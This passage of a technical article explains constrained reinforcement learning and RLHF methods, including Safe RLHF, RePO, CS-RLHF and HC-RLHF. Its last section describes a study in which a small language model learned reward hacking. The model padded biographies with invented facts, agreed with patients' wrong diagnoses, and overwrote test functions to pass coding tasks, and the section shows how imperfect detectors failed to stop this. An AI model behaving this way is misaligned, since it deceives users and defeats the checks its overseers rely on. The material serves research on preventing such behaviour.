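3. Update the policy to increase E + λT with the new λ.

This means developers don't have to guess a weight, and the weight can follow changes in what the system can do. In the earlier example of an exploit that grew stronger, honest work earned T = 1 and E = 0.6, and the exploit earned T = 0.2. With a floor of 0.9 on average T, the optimal multiplier is 3 if the exploit earns E = 3 and 11.75 if it earns E = 10. The example's fixed weight of 0.1 corresponds to a multiplier of 9, which is too low for the stronger exploit. An adaptive multiplier could rise as training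 found that exploit, but it would not eliminate it. The constrained optimum uses all the slack above the floor, so it exploits in one case out of eight, whatever multiplier is needed to enforce the floor.

In the two-action case, suppose the policy always switches to the best action for the current λ, and each update changes λ by 0.1 times the shortfall or excess. While λ is below 1, the policy chooses b, T is 0.7 short of the floor, and λ rises by 0.07 per round. Once λ passes 1, the policy chooses a, T is 0.3 above the floor, and λ falls by 0.03 per round. Because the rises are larger than the falls, the policy chooses a in 70% of rounds and b in 30%. The average T over training is exactly at the floor of 0.7, but the policy uses only one action in each round, so a developer who stops after a round with b deploys a system with T = 0.

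The average meets the floor because λ accumulates past shortfalls. Over K rounds, λ rises by at least the step size times the sum of the shortfalls, where any excess over the floor counts as a negative shortfall. The average shortfall is therefore at most the total rise in λ divided by K times the step size. If λ stays bounded, this upper bound shrinks towards zero as K grows. In the two-action case λ never exceeds 1.07, so after 1,000 rounds the average T is at least 0.689.

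Gradual policy updates do not remove the problem. If x = λ−1 and y = p − 0.7, the Lagrangian in the two-action case is 0.3 + xy, and training lowers it by changing x and raises it by changing y. With step size η, each update is

x → x − ηy and y → y + ηx

Each step then multiplies the squared distance from the solution, x² + y², by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps until p reaches 0 or 1. The multiplier and the policy spiral outward around the solution, so their averages over time can be close to it even though they are moving away.

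Researchers therefore distinguish average-iterate convergence, in which the average over training approaches the solution, from last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy does. Zahavy and colleagues prove average-iterate convergence for their method, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. To deploy the average, developers would have to keep every past policy and pick one at random for each episode. They could not average the networks' parameters instead, because the resulting network would not generally behave like a mixture of the originals.

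Szepesvári suggests changing λ much faster than the policy. In a simulation with two actions and a floor of 0.5, the policy converged when the step size was larger for λ, but kept swinging between its extremes when the step size was larger for the policy. He observes that nearly all published methods with two speeds change the policy faster. His suggestion is only a partial remedy, since he had not seen a complete proof that it works and found the oscillations and slow convergence worrying even in this simple case.

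### Adding the multipliers to the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policy may never settle and keep adjusting the multipliers after training. They call this state augmentation, because the policy receives the current multipliers as part of its description of the situation. During training, the algorithm samples many multiplier values, and the policy learns to maximise the weighted sum for each. In use, the system repeatedly acts for a short period, compares the rewards collected with the floors, and updates the multipliers.

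In the monitoring task, time away from R1 raises λ₁ until the robot goes there and stays. λ₁ then falls, and the robot leaves. The policy at any one moment is wrong, but over a run of 10,000 steps the robot spent a third of its time in R1 on average. The multipliers act as a memory of how much more time the robot needs to spend in each region. A robot with an ordinary memory could achieve the same result without random choice by repeating the cycle R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2.

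The paper proves that the long-run averages meet every floor with probability 1. The average objective comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size for the multipliers and B is the largest difference between a reward and its floor. In a larger test, a simulated robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square, and met all four requirements in each of 100 runs.

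Meeting a constraint on average, like alternating between actions within an episode, suits patrolling better than medical advice. With a floor on average accuracy, a medical assistant could flatter patients until a shortfall built up, then answer accurately until the average returned to the floor.

### Oscillation and the optimistic gradient

Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) show in *ReLOAD* how badly the last policy can fail. They trained Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when they averaged several runs. In a single run, the robot alternated between walking upright, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which satisfied it but wasn't walking. Its final behaviour depended on when training stopped.

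The swings were mild when the limit was close to the lowest or highest possible value. If a limit is almost impossible to meet, λ keeps rising and the constraint dominates. If it is almost impossible to break, λ falls to zero and the constraint stops affecting training. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the limits in an existing benchmark were extreme in this sense, so good results there are weak evidence of how well a method handles intermediate limits, where a real trade-off exists.

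Their repair replaces the current gradient with an optimistic one:

2 × current gradient − previous gradient

An optimistic update adds the latest change in the gradient to the gradient, as a guess about where it is heading. On a circular path, this correction points inwards. In the xy example with a step size of 0.1, ordinary updates increase the squared distance from the solution by 1% per step, while optimistic updates eventually reduce it by about 1% per step. Both the policy and the multiplier need the correction. Developers would find it much easier to change only the multiplier's update, but Moskovitz and colleagues prove that correcting only one of the two can fail.

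For neural networks, ReLOAD keeps a copy of the previous value network, which estimates how good each action is. It evaluates the old and new networks on the same data, so that the difference between them comes from the change in the networks and not the sample. With this method, Walker learned to move forward on its knees, which satisfied both the limit and the task. A simulated arm with a speed limit, which had previously either stopped on its target or swung in circles, learned to move quickly while keeping its tip in the target area.

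The researchers also tested a fixed multiplier, set to the average of the final multipliers from the ordinary adaptive runs. ReLOAD scored higher on all five tasks that they had selected for oscillation. This result matches the theory's prediction, but the comparison does not isolate the scalarization fallacy because the fixed multiplier was only an estimate of the optimal one. When ReLOAD converges, the multiplier λ also stops changing, and the policy maximises a fixed sum. The changing multiplier matters because it guides training to the maximiser that meets the limit. The proof of convergence covers problems written in terms of visit frequencies, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a comparable theory for neural networks.

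### Last-iterate results for language models

Ding and colleagues gave two methods for which the policy itself provably converges at a known rate. The first adds a bonus for randomness (entropy) and a small quadratic term in λ, which together leave only one saddle point. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about a million times as many updates to reduce the error tenfold. The second, an optimistic method, needs a number of updates that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the desired precision. They also point out that training against a slightly stricter floor can ensure that the last policy meets the real floor.

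*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) extends the optimistic approach to RLHF with a KL penalty. Each round predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses those predictions to update both. If training can choose any probability distribution over answers, the distance from the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. For a neural network, the theorem guarantees only that the policy reaches a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the errors in each update and on the smallest probability of any answer. That probability is tiny for long answers, so the guarantee may be loose for a real language model.

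Their small example is almost the same as the two-action case. The policy may choose the rewarding action at most 30% of the time, the reference model already chooses it exactly 30% of the time, and β is 0.05. With step sizes of 0.6, ordinary updates oscillated and optimistic updates converged. Simultaneous ordinary updates would also have converged with step sizes below about 0.24, because they are stable near the solution when the step size times 0.3 × 0.7 is less than β.

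The same applies to the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model based on Alpaca. Li, Ju and Shroff trained it on about 27,000 prompts for helpfulness with a constraint on safety, and chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored better on both helpfulness and safety. But the implementation applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier and updated the policy with ordinary PPO, so the experiment did not test the full algorithm in the theorem. The evaluation also used the same kind of learned reward and safety scores as the training, so it could not show whether the model had learned to exploit them.

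### When the right fixed weight does work

The scalarization fallacy depends on ties, and a KL or entropy term can remove them. With a KL penalty, each fixed multiplier λ has a unique best policy, given by the earlier formula with E + λT as the reward. If λ equals the optimal multiplier λ\* for the penalised problem, this policy is also the constrained solution, because the constrained solution maximises the Lagrangian at λ\*. A developer with the right fixed weight could then get the constrained solution by training on the sum.

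In the two-action case, suppose the reference model chooses a and b equally often. The best policy has

log(p/(1−p)) = (λ−1)/β

so p = 0.7 requires λ = 1 + 0.847β. The table shows this multiplier for three values of β, and what happens if the developer sets it 0.05 too low.

| β | Multiplier that gives T = 0.7 | T if the multiplier is 0.05 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.847 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1.085 | 0.59 |
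| 0.01 | 1.008 | 0.02 |

With a weak penalty, the policy is unique in theory but changes so sharply with λ that a fixed weight is nearly as unreliable as it is without a penalty. A small error in the weight hardly matters if the penalty is strong, but a strong penalty also limits how much E the system can gain.

The right weight also changes with the rewards and the reference model. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1.085, T is 0.7. If the system finds a better version of b that earns E = 1.1 instead of 1, T falls to 0.46. If b still earns 1 but the reference model chooses a only 30% of the time instead of half, T falls to 0.5. A new mix of prompts can have a similar effect, because the floor applies to the average over all prompts.

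Li, Ju and Shroff describe "one-shot" methods that calculate the multiplier in advance. Substituting the formula for the best policy into the Lagrangian leaves a convex function of λ alone, which is much easier to minimise than a full training problem. Developers can estimate this function from the reference model's answers, find λ\* and train once with a fixed weight. But the calculation assumes that the network will reach the policy in the formula, and it may not. The calculation also depends on the sampled answers. If the reference model produces an exploit once in a million answers, a sample of a few thousand will probably not include it, and the calculated weight on T will be too low if training later finds it.

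## Fixed and adaptive weights compared in RLHF

A developer who knew the right fixed weight for a KL penalty could reach the same policy as constrained training. But nobody knows that weight in advance, and it can change as the model learns. In 2023, researchers began to measure how much this matters for language models, using models that are very small by today's standards. Later work has mostly tried to fix weaknesses in the constraint itself.

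### Seven fixed weights against an adaptive multiplier

In October 2023, *Safe RLHF* described training Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, to be helpful without being harmful. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They also ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Asking separately raised the crowdworkers' agreement rate from 62% for a single overall preference to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety.

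The researchers fitted a reward model R to the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model C to the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. A positive cost means the answer is unsafe. R serves as the exploitable objective E and −C as the trusted objective T, although both are learned models.

The fixed-weight runs maximised R − νC, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. This is a weighted sum with w = 1/(1+ν), so w ranged from 0.99 down to 0.01. The adaptive run replaced ν with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which started at 1 and followed the rule

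log λ → log λ + 0.01 × λ × (average cost)

An average cost of 5 would therefore raise λ by about 5% at the first update, and a negative average would lower it.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of the original Alpaca-7B. At the lowest weights (0.01 and 0.5) and the highest (5 and above), training improved one objective at the expense of the other. The middle weights of 1 and 2 still gave smaller improvements than the adaptive multiplier. *Safe RLHF* attributes the difference to λ shrinking once the model meets the limit, which lets training concentrate on helpfulness again.

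This is good evidence that an adaptive multiplier saves developers from guessing the weight. It is weaker evidence against fixed weights, because the sweep had wide gaps and an untested weight, such as 1.5 or 3, might have done as well.

In the paper's best-known result, the share of answers people judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds of training. This drop reflects the whole procedure, not just the adaptive multiplier, because the later rounds also added new labels, prompts from researchers who had deliberately attacked the model, and a stricter limit of −3 on the average cost.

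### Capping the exploitable rewards

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to limit the exploitable rewards themselves, so that training would no longer raise them once they stopped being useful. *Safe RLHF* instead sets a limit on harm and lets the helpfulness reward rise as far as it can.

They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line in conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches the line a person wrote. The other was 1 if a classifier assigned both lines the same intent, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. In place of human judgement, they used an average of six automatic measures of overlap and diversity. They chose these because optimising either reward too hard would eventually lower them, and did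 not intend them as a model of human preferences.

When the researchers trained on either reward alone without a KL penalty, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward's value at the peak of the evaluation score its proxy point. Training on both rewards moves the proxy points, because the rewards are correlated and training on one also changes the other. The researchers therefore fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from both rewards and took its highest point, where METEOR was 0.23 and intent was 0.48. These joint values worked better as thresholds than the proxy points found for each reward separately.

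They compared five ways of using the two rewards.

| Method | What training aims for | Requirement on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A high weighted sum, with a limit on KL divergence | None |
| PPO-SAT | A small weighted squared distance from the proxy points | None |
| All-PPO | A high weighted sum, with a limit on KL divergence | At most its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the initial model | At least its proxy point |
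| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the initial model | Equal to its proxy point |

In ξ-PPO, the multiplier that weights a reward can fall below zero if the reward passes its proxy point. Training then pushes the reward back down, which a fixed positive weight cannot do.

The two methods that aimed to stay close to the initial model had the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead. μ-PPO let the intent reward rise above its proxy point because it set only a minimum for that reward. All-PPO kept both rewards below their caps but scored lower, probably because its training was less stable. Tuning the fixed weights used ten runs, the same number as finding the proxy points, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

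Fixed weights also suit only a particular length of training. When training ran for 384,000 steps instead of 128,000, ξ-PPO held up better than PPO with its tuned weights.

However, the constrained method depends heavily on its thresholds. When they were 10% too low, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. When they were 10% too high, training ignored closeness to the initial model and pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, which also gave a worse result.

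Finding accurate thresholds requires some access to the true evaluation. This was easy to get with automatic measures, but human judgements would be expensive to collect. The researchers also tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run twice the usual length. The search did well, but they warn that the range of workable thresholds was small, so the initial guesses may already have been good.

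A policy can also use exploits while keeping its average reward under a cap. In the earlier example, honest work earned E = 0.6 and a strong exploit earned 10. A policy that uses the exploit in 6% of cases and earns nothing in the rest also averages 0.6, so it meets the same cap as honest work. The risk was smaller in these experiments because both rewards run from 0 to 1.

### Penalising each unsafe answer

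Limits on average harm have a similar weakness, the safety compensation described earlier. To prevent it, Peng and colleagues developed Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). A very safe answer then counts as 0 instead of a large negative number. In their example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5, this changes the average from −2.5 to 2.5. The rectified average can reach zero only if essentially every answer is safe.

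In the medical assistant example, suppose the floor is 70 for both types of question. The agreeable policy falls 20 points short for patients with a mistaken belief, who make up half of the total, so its average shortfall is 10. If training maximises approval minus λ times the average shortfall, the agreeable policy scores 90 − 10λ. The gentle policy has no shortfall and scores 72, so it wins for every λ above 1.8. In the ordinary weighted sum, the gentle policy wins only when w, the weight on accuracy, is between about 0.29 and 0.40. Above that range, the plain policy wins.

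With λ fixed, RePO's objective is still a weighted sum, but its trusted score stops rising once an answer is safe. Any finite λ can still let some slightly unsafe answers score highest. If an answer has a cost of 0.1 and earns 2 more points of reward than the best safe answer, the safe answer scores higher only if λ exceeds 20.

RePO raises λ after each batch in proportion to the average rectified cost, up to a maximum, and never lowers it. A Lagrange multiplier falls when the policy does better than the constraint requires, but no policy can do better than zero violations. RePO trains only for helpfulness on safe answers. On unsafe answers, it combines the reward, weighted by 1/(1+λ), with the cost, weighted by λ/(1+λ).

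Peng and colleagues compared this method with Safe RLHF on two starting models.

| Starting model | Further training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
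| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF kept the average cost far below zero on both models, yet 9% of one model's answers and 23% of the other's were unsafe. With RePO, these shares were 4% and 9%. RePO also raised the average helpfulness reward slightly above its starting level, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it.

Peng and colleagues used the same cost model for training and evaluation, so its scores may be too favourable to both methods. The GPT-4 evaluation supports the ranking but found many more unsafe answers. Most of its prompts came from other datasets, so the gap between the last two columns does not directly measure the cost model's errors.

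*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than only the average. The trained model's chance of exceeding any cost must be no greater than a reference model's, a condition known as first-order stochastic dominance. Suppose the reference model gives two answers with costs of −1 and 2. A model whose answers have costs of −10 and 5 has a lower average but fails the condition, because half of its answers have costs above 2 and none of the reference model's do. The method approximates the condition with a smooth function that training can optimise. Versions that put more weight on the worst costs usually beat Safe RLHF on harmlessness for unfamiliar prompts. But the constraint is relative to the reference model, so if that model is often unsafe, the trained model may be too.

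### A fixed penalty that stops at the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, dispensed with the adaptive multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

average reward − λ × max(average cost − d, 0)

where d is the limit and λ is fixed. The penalty acts only while the average cost is above the limit. In a plain weighted sum, by contrast, extra safety always earns something, and training may give up reward to get it.

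The table compares the Lagrangian with a rectified penalty at λ = 2 in the earlier two-action case, with its floor of 0.7 on T.

| Policy | T | E | E + 2(T − 0.7) | E − 2 × max(0.7 − T, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always b | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| a in 70% of cases | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always a | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The Lagrangian always selects policy a and obtains none of E. The rectified penalty selects the constrained solution for every λ above 1. No fixed weight in a plain sum makes that solution the unique optimum.

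Pandit and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy for the penalised objective exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the constrained solution. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, λ = 20 is enough. (The theorem in the paper also allows negative rewards, down to −R_max, but the proof does not. In that case λ must be twice as large.)

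The paper argues that Lagrangian methods cannot offer such a guarantee, because they meet the constraint only on average over training, and averaging the parameters of large models isn't useful. This objection is fair for the basic adaptive method but too strong as a general claim, since optimistic updates can make the final policy converge in some settings, and a KL penalty can make the best policy for a fixed multiplier unique. The CS-RLHF theorem also describes the maximiser, which training may not reach. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate λ in their experiments without knowing R_max, so they did not establish that the theorem's condition held.

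The researchers' tests of different penalties suggest that training did miss the maximiser. With λ fixed at 30, all answers were safe but many became much less helpful, although in theory raising λ beyond the level needed to enforce the limit should not reduce helpfulness. One possible reason is that the gradient changes abruptly at the limit. In the two-action case with λ = 30, training pushes T up 29 times as hard just below the floor as it pushes T down just above it, so large steps can overshoot. When λ could vary between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) remained unsafe. This comparison changed both the size of λ and whether it could adapt, so the two effects cannot be separated.

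CS-RLHF also lets safe answers compensate for unsafe ones, because it applies the maximum after averaging. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety only on average, and argue that a constraint on every possible answer would make training brittle.

Human evaluators compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, CS-RLHF won 59% of comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. But CS-RLHF uses a new cost model as well as a fixed penalty, and the researchers leave separating their effects to future work.

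### When the cost model is wrong

A constraint on a learned cost can only be as reliable as the cost model. In the three rounds of *Safe RLHF*, the cost models matched human judgements of which of two answers was more harmful in 74–76% of test cases, and of whether an answer was safe in 85–96%. Training optimises for answers with a high reward and a low measured cost, so if the cost model fails to detect some kind of harm, the constraint does nothing to prevent it.

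Cost models can also rate safe answers as unsafe. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, Safe RLHF's cost model rated a refusal as unsafe, apparently because it contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". The researchers also scored 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF with both cost models. Safe RLHF's own model rated only 94 of them as safe, while the new one rated 786 as safe, and human experts agreed with the new model on 714 of those.

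These figures are hard to reconcile with the results for RePO, where a Safe RLHF cost model passed 91% of the answers from Alpaca-7B after Safe RLHF training. The different prompts may explain part of the gap, but it is so large that a cost model's pass rate on one set of prompts is a poor guide to its pass rate on another. Experts also judged 72 of the 786 answers that the new cost model passed, or about one in eleven, to be unsafe.

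Pandit and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the false alarms. Suppose one answer is very safe, with a cost of −0.9, and another is safe but slightly worse. Human comparisons push the cost of the slightly worse answer up, while its safety label pushes it below zero. Five answers give ten possible comparisons but only five labels, so comparisons may count twice as much as labels. In that case, the best-fitting cost for the slightly worse answer is about 0.1, which wrongly classifies it as unsafe.

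But the training formula in *Safe RLHF* includes the labels of both answers with every comparison, so the weight on labels grows with the number of comparisons. When labels and comparisons have equal weight, the best-fitting cost in the same example is −0.45, which still classifies the answer as safe. The false alarms may be real, but this argument does not explain them. Sensitivity to particular words, which Pandit and colleagues also blame, seems a more likely cause. They trained their own cost model only on safe and unsafe labels, using 2,500 examples that included harmless answers with alarming words.

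### Testing the constraint on new prompts

Even with a perfect cost model, developers can only estimate the average cost from a sample. A policy may meet the limit on its training prompts by luck or by fitting their peculiarities. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, addressed this problem with a method called HC-RLHF. It has three steps:

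1. Set aside some of the prompts for a safety test.
2. Train on the others with an adaptive multiplier and a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.
3. Run the trained model on the reserved prompts and calculate an upper bound on its average cost. Release the model only if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise report that the method found no solution.

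With m reserved prompts, the upper bound is

average cost + t × (standard deviation of the costs)/√m

where t is about 1.28 for 90% confidence and a large sample. If the standard deviation were 10 and developers reserved 4,000 prompts, the average in the test would have to be at least 0.2 below the limit. The pessimistic constraint in training makes the model more likely to pass.

The method guarantees at most a 10% chance, or any other level the developer chooses, of releasing a model whose average cost is over the limit. The researchers checked this with 30 training runs of Qwen2-1.5B, each on 1,000 prompts, and none produced a model over the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 runs would be only about 4%. But every model also passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show that the test can reject a model over the limit.

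In another experiment, they trained Llama3.2-3B with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Safe RLHF met the first three limits and missed the two strictest, while HC-RLHF met all five. Each result comes from a single run.

The guarantee covers only the average cost, as the cost model measures it, on prompts like those in the test. It would no longer hold if users began to send more harmful prompts or found new ways to phrase them. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues also fitted their cost model only to comparisons, without the safety labels used in *Safe RLHF*. The model's zero is therefore arbitrary, and the limit has no clear meaning. Even if the statistical test is valid, an average cost below zero does not mean that the typical answer is safe.

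### Calibrating one weight for a frozen model

A constraint can also guide the choice of answers without any further training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, did this with best-of-n selection from an unchanged model, ranking the answers by

reward − λ × cost

The method, LARA, uses a fixed weighted sum but calculates λ from a limit on the average cost, as the one-shot training methods do. It predicts the average cost at any λ from sample answers to a small set of calibration prompts. The predicted cost never rises as λ increases, so LARA can find the right λ by repeatedly halving a range, keeping the upper half if the predicted cost at the midpoint is over the limit and the lower half otherwise.

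On Llama-3.2-3B, the calculated weight was 0.6. Smaller weights broke the limit, and larger ones met it but gave less helpful answers. This fits the theory that a fixed weight can work when a KL penalty makes the best policy unique. Best-of-n selection only approximates that policy, so the calculation alone did not guarantee that the weight would meet the limit.

Safe RLHF still gave the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness on 1,024 test prompts, whether separate reward and cost models or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the responses. LARA's advantage is that developers can change the limit without retraining the model.

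The apparent effect of the weight depended on the judge. By the reward and cost models' scores, a weight of zero produced very harmful answers, and a weight of 2 reduced helpfulness for little gain in safety. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed across weights. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, which suggests that it was largely rating overall quality. The weight sweep in *Safe RLHF* used GPT-4 as the judge, which could hide real differences between weights if GPT-4 also blends the two qualities.

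LARA limits only the average cost, and its weight λ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues suggest recalculating λ on many random resamples of the calibration prompts and using one of the higher values. This allows for chance variation among similar prompts, but not for kinds of prompt missing from the calibration set.

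## Language-model training runs in which the exploitable reward won

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that training could make a language model more accurate when one weight was 1, but make it invent facts when that weight was 2. This happened in one of three settings they built to study reward hacking. In all three, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, without prompting it to cheat, and repeated each experiment ten times with the data in a different order.

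### Biographies with more claims and fewer facts

In the first setting, the model wrote one-paragraph biographies of famous people. One language model listed the checkable claims in each paragraph, and another compared them with the opening of the person's Wikipedia page. The reward added up three scores between 0 and 1:

- detail, the number of claims divided by 15, with a maximum of 1
- correctness, the share of claims that the page supported
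- quality, a rating of the paragraph by a third language model

Training also penalized very simple sentences. The three scores had equal weights in the control runs, and detail counted double in the other runs. The table gives the average scores on test prompts.

| Score | Before training | Trained with equal weights | Trained with detail doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
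| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

Before training, a typical paragraph made four or five claims, and the page supported about one of them. With detail doubled, it made about fourteen, and the page supported one or two. The model padded its paragraphs with exact dates, institutions and award years that sounded plausible but were often wrong.

The correctness score may be slightly too low. The checker saw only about the first 2,000 tokens of each page and rejected any detail it could not find there, even if it was true. But the researchers report that shortening the pages made only a small difference, and people agreed with 88.5% of the checker's verdicts in a blind test.

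To see why the weight mattered so much, suppose a model can state four facts that the page supports and add any number of false claims. The last two columns leave out quality.

| Claims | Correctness | Detail | Sum with equal weights | Sum with detail doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.07 | 1.47 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.03 | 1.57 |
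| 15 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 2.27 |

A model that starts with seven claims can raise the equally weighted sum by dropping a false one, but if the weight on detail is doubled, it scores higher by adding another. At equal weights, the honest paragraph of four claims and the padded one of fifteen get the same score, however many facts the model knows. Any larger weight on detail makes padding the better policy.

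The model trained with double weight on detail scores 1.46 on the equally weighted sum, while the model trained on that sum itself scores at most 1.40. Writing accurate biographies was therefore not the best policy under equal weights. Correctness stayed high because training did not find the padded biographies that would have scored higher, and a longer or more thorough search might have found them.

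Wong and colleagues point out that fifteen correct claims would have earned far more reward than fifteen mostly false ones. But a small model may not know fifteen facts about each person, and it can easily invent claims.

They also tried penalising biographies that a separate language model flagged as reward hacking. Their best version eliminated reward hacking, which they defined as correctness below 0.20 and detail above 0.70, but correctness reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 from training with equal weights and no detector.

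### A smaller payment that is easier to earn

In the second setting, the model answered patients' questions from an online medical service. The researchers added a leading question to each one, suggesting a diagnosis that was right half the time. A language model then compared the answer with a physician's reply. An answer scored 1.0 if it matched the physician's, 0.5 if it was wrong but agreed with the patient, and 0 otherwise.

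The model learned to agree with the patient's mistakes, although the best possible policy under this reward never does, because the physician's answer always earns a higher reward. Agreeing with a wrong suggestion earns 0.5 every time. By the earlier condition for hard questions (with w = 1/3), agreeing therefore has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever that attempt has less than a 1/2 chance of matching the physician. The researchers had chosen difficult questions, which the model initially answered correctly only about 25% of the time.

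Agreeing is even more attractive if the model cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones. A policy that always agrees earns 1.0 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest, an average of 0.75, without using any medical knowledge. A policy that ignores the suggestions would have to be right more than 75% of the time to beat it. Always agreeing also matches the physician on half the questions, which is better than 25%. Like the agreeable policy, it could therefore meet a floor on average accuracy while misleading every patient who suggests a wrong diagnosis.

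The training algorithm also can't reinforce a correct answer unless the model produces one. It compares groups of 16 answers to the same question, and if the model answers correctly 2% of the time, about 72% of these groups contain no correct answer. An answer that agrees with the patient then has the highest score in the group, so training makes agreement more likely. Because rewards are normalised within the group, the update is as strong as it would be for a reward of 1.0. As agreement becomes more common, correct answers become rarer, and the model has fewer chances to learn from the larger reward they receive.

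The model's tone changed too, although the reward did not directly depend on tone. It more often told patients that they were absolutely right, and it sometimes mentioned the correct diagnosis only as an unlikely alternative to the patient's. With improved detectors and easier training questions, the rate of agreeing with mistakes fell by 22–23 percentage points, to about the level of models trained without the loophole. Accuracy on questions without a suggestion hardly changed.

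### What a penalty for cheating has to achieve

In the third setting, the model wrote programs to solve problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. It received a reward of 3.0 if its program passed all the tests and 0.5 if the code compiled. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, so the model could replace that function by writing its own with the same name, and then pass without solving the problem. In all ten runs without a detector, the model was cheating by the end.

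The researchers then subtracted 3.0 whenever a detector flagged an answer. Suppose the detector is 90% accurate, so that it catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. Cheating always earns the full 3.5 before the penalty, so its expected reward is

3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

When cheating typically took hold, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. If an honest attempt always compiles, its expected reward is

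0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Trying to solve the problem therefore earns more reward than cheating, but only because the model is already fairly good at it. At its initial success rate of 20%, honest attempts would earn 0.8, the same as cheating. With a detector that is 70% accurate and a success rate of 35%, cheating would earn 1.40 and honest attempts 0.65. The penalty would have to exceed about 4.9 for honest attempts to earn more. If the detector is right only half of the time, no penalty is large enough, because it would penalize honest attempts as often as cheating.

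Wong and colleagues simulated detectors with random errors by flipping some of the true labels. They compared these with two real detectors, a language-model judge and a probe (a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity). The table shows the same calculation for all four detectors, using the real detectors' error rates before training.

| Detector | Cheating caught | Honest attempts flagged | Expected reward for cheating | Expected reward for trying |
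|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, random errors | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 70% accurate, random errors | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Language-model judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Most runs with the real detectors still ended in cheating. The simulated detectors suppressed it at least as well as real ones of the same or higher accuracy, and the researchers conclude that the pattern of errors may matter more than their number. Part of the difference can be explained more simply by the judge's errors, most of which were missed cheating, the kind that raises the reward for cheating. The judge was 86% accurate overall, but with a detector of the same accuracy and random errors, trying would have been rewarded more than cheating, 1.13 to 0.92.

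This explanation does not account for why the detector with 70% accuracy did at least as well as the judge, even though the arithmetic is much less favourable to it. Models can adapt to a detector whose mistakes follow a pattern, so the detector's accuracy before training can overstate the protection it gives.

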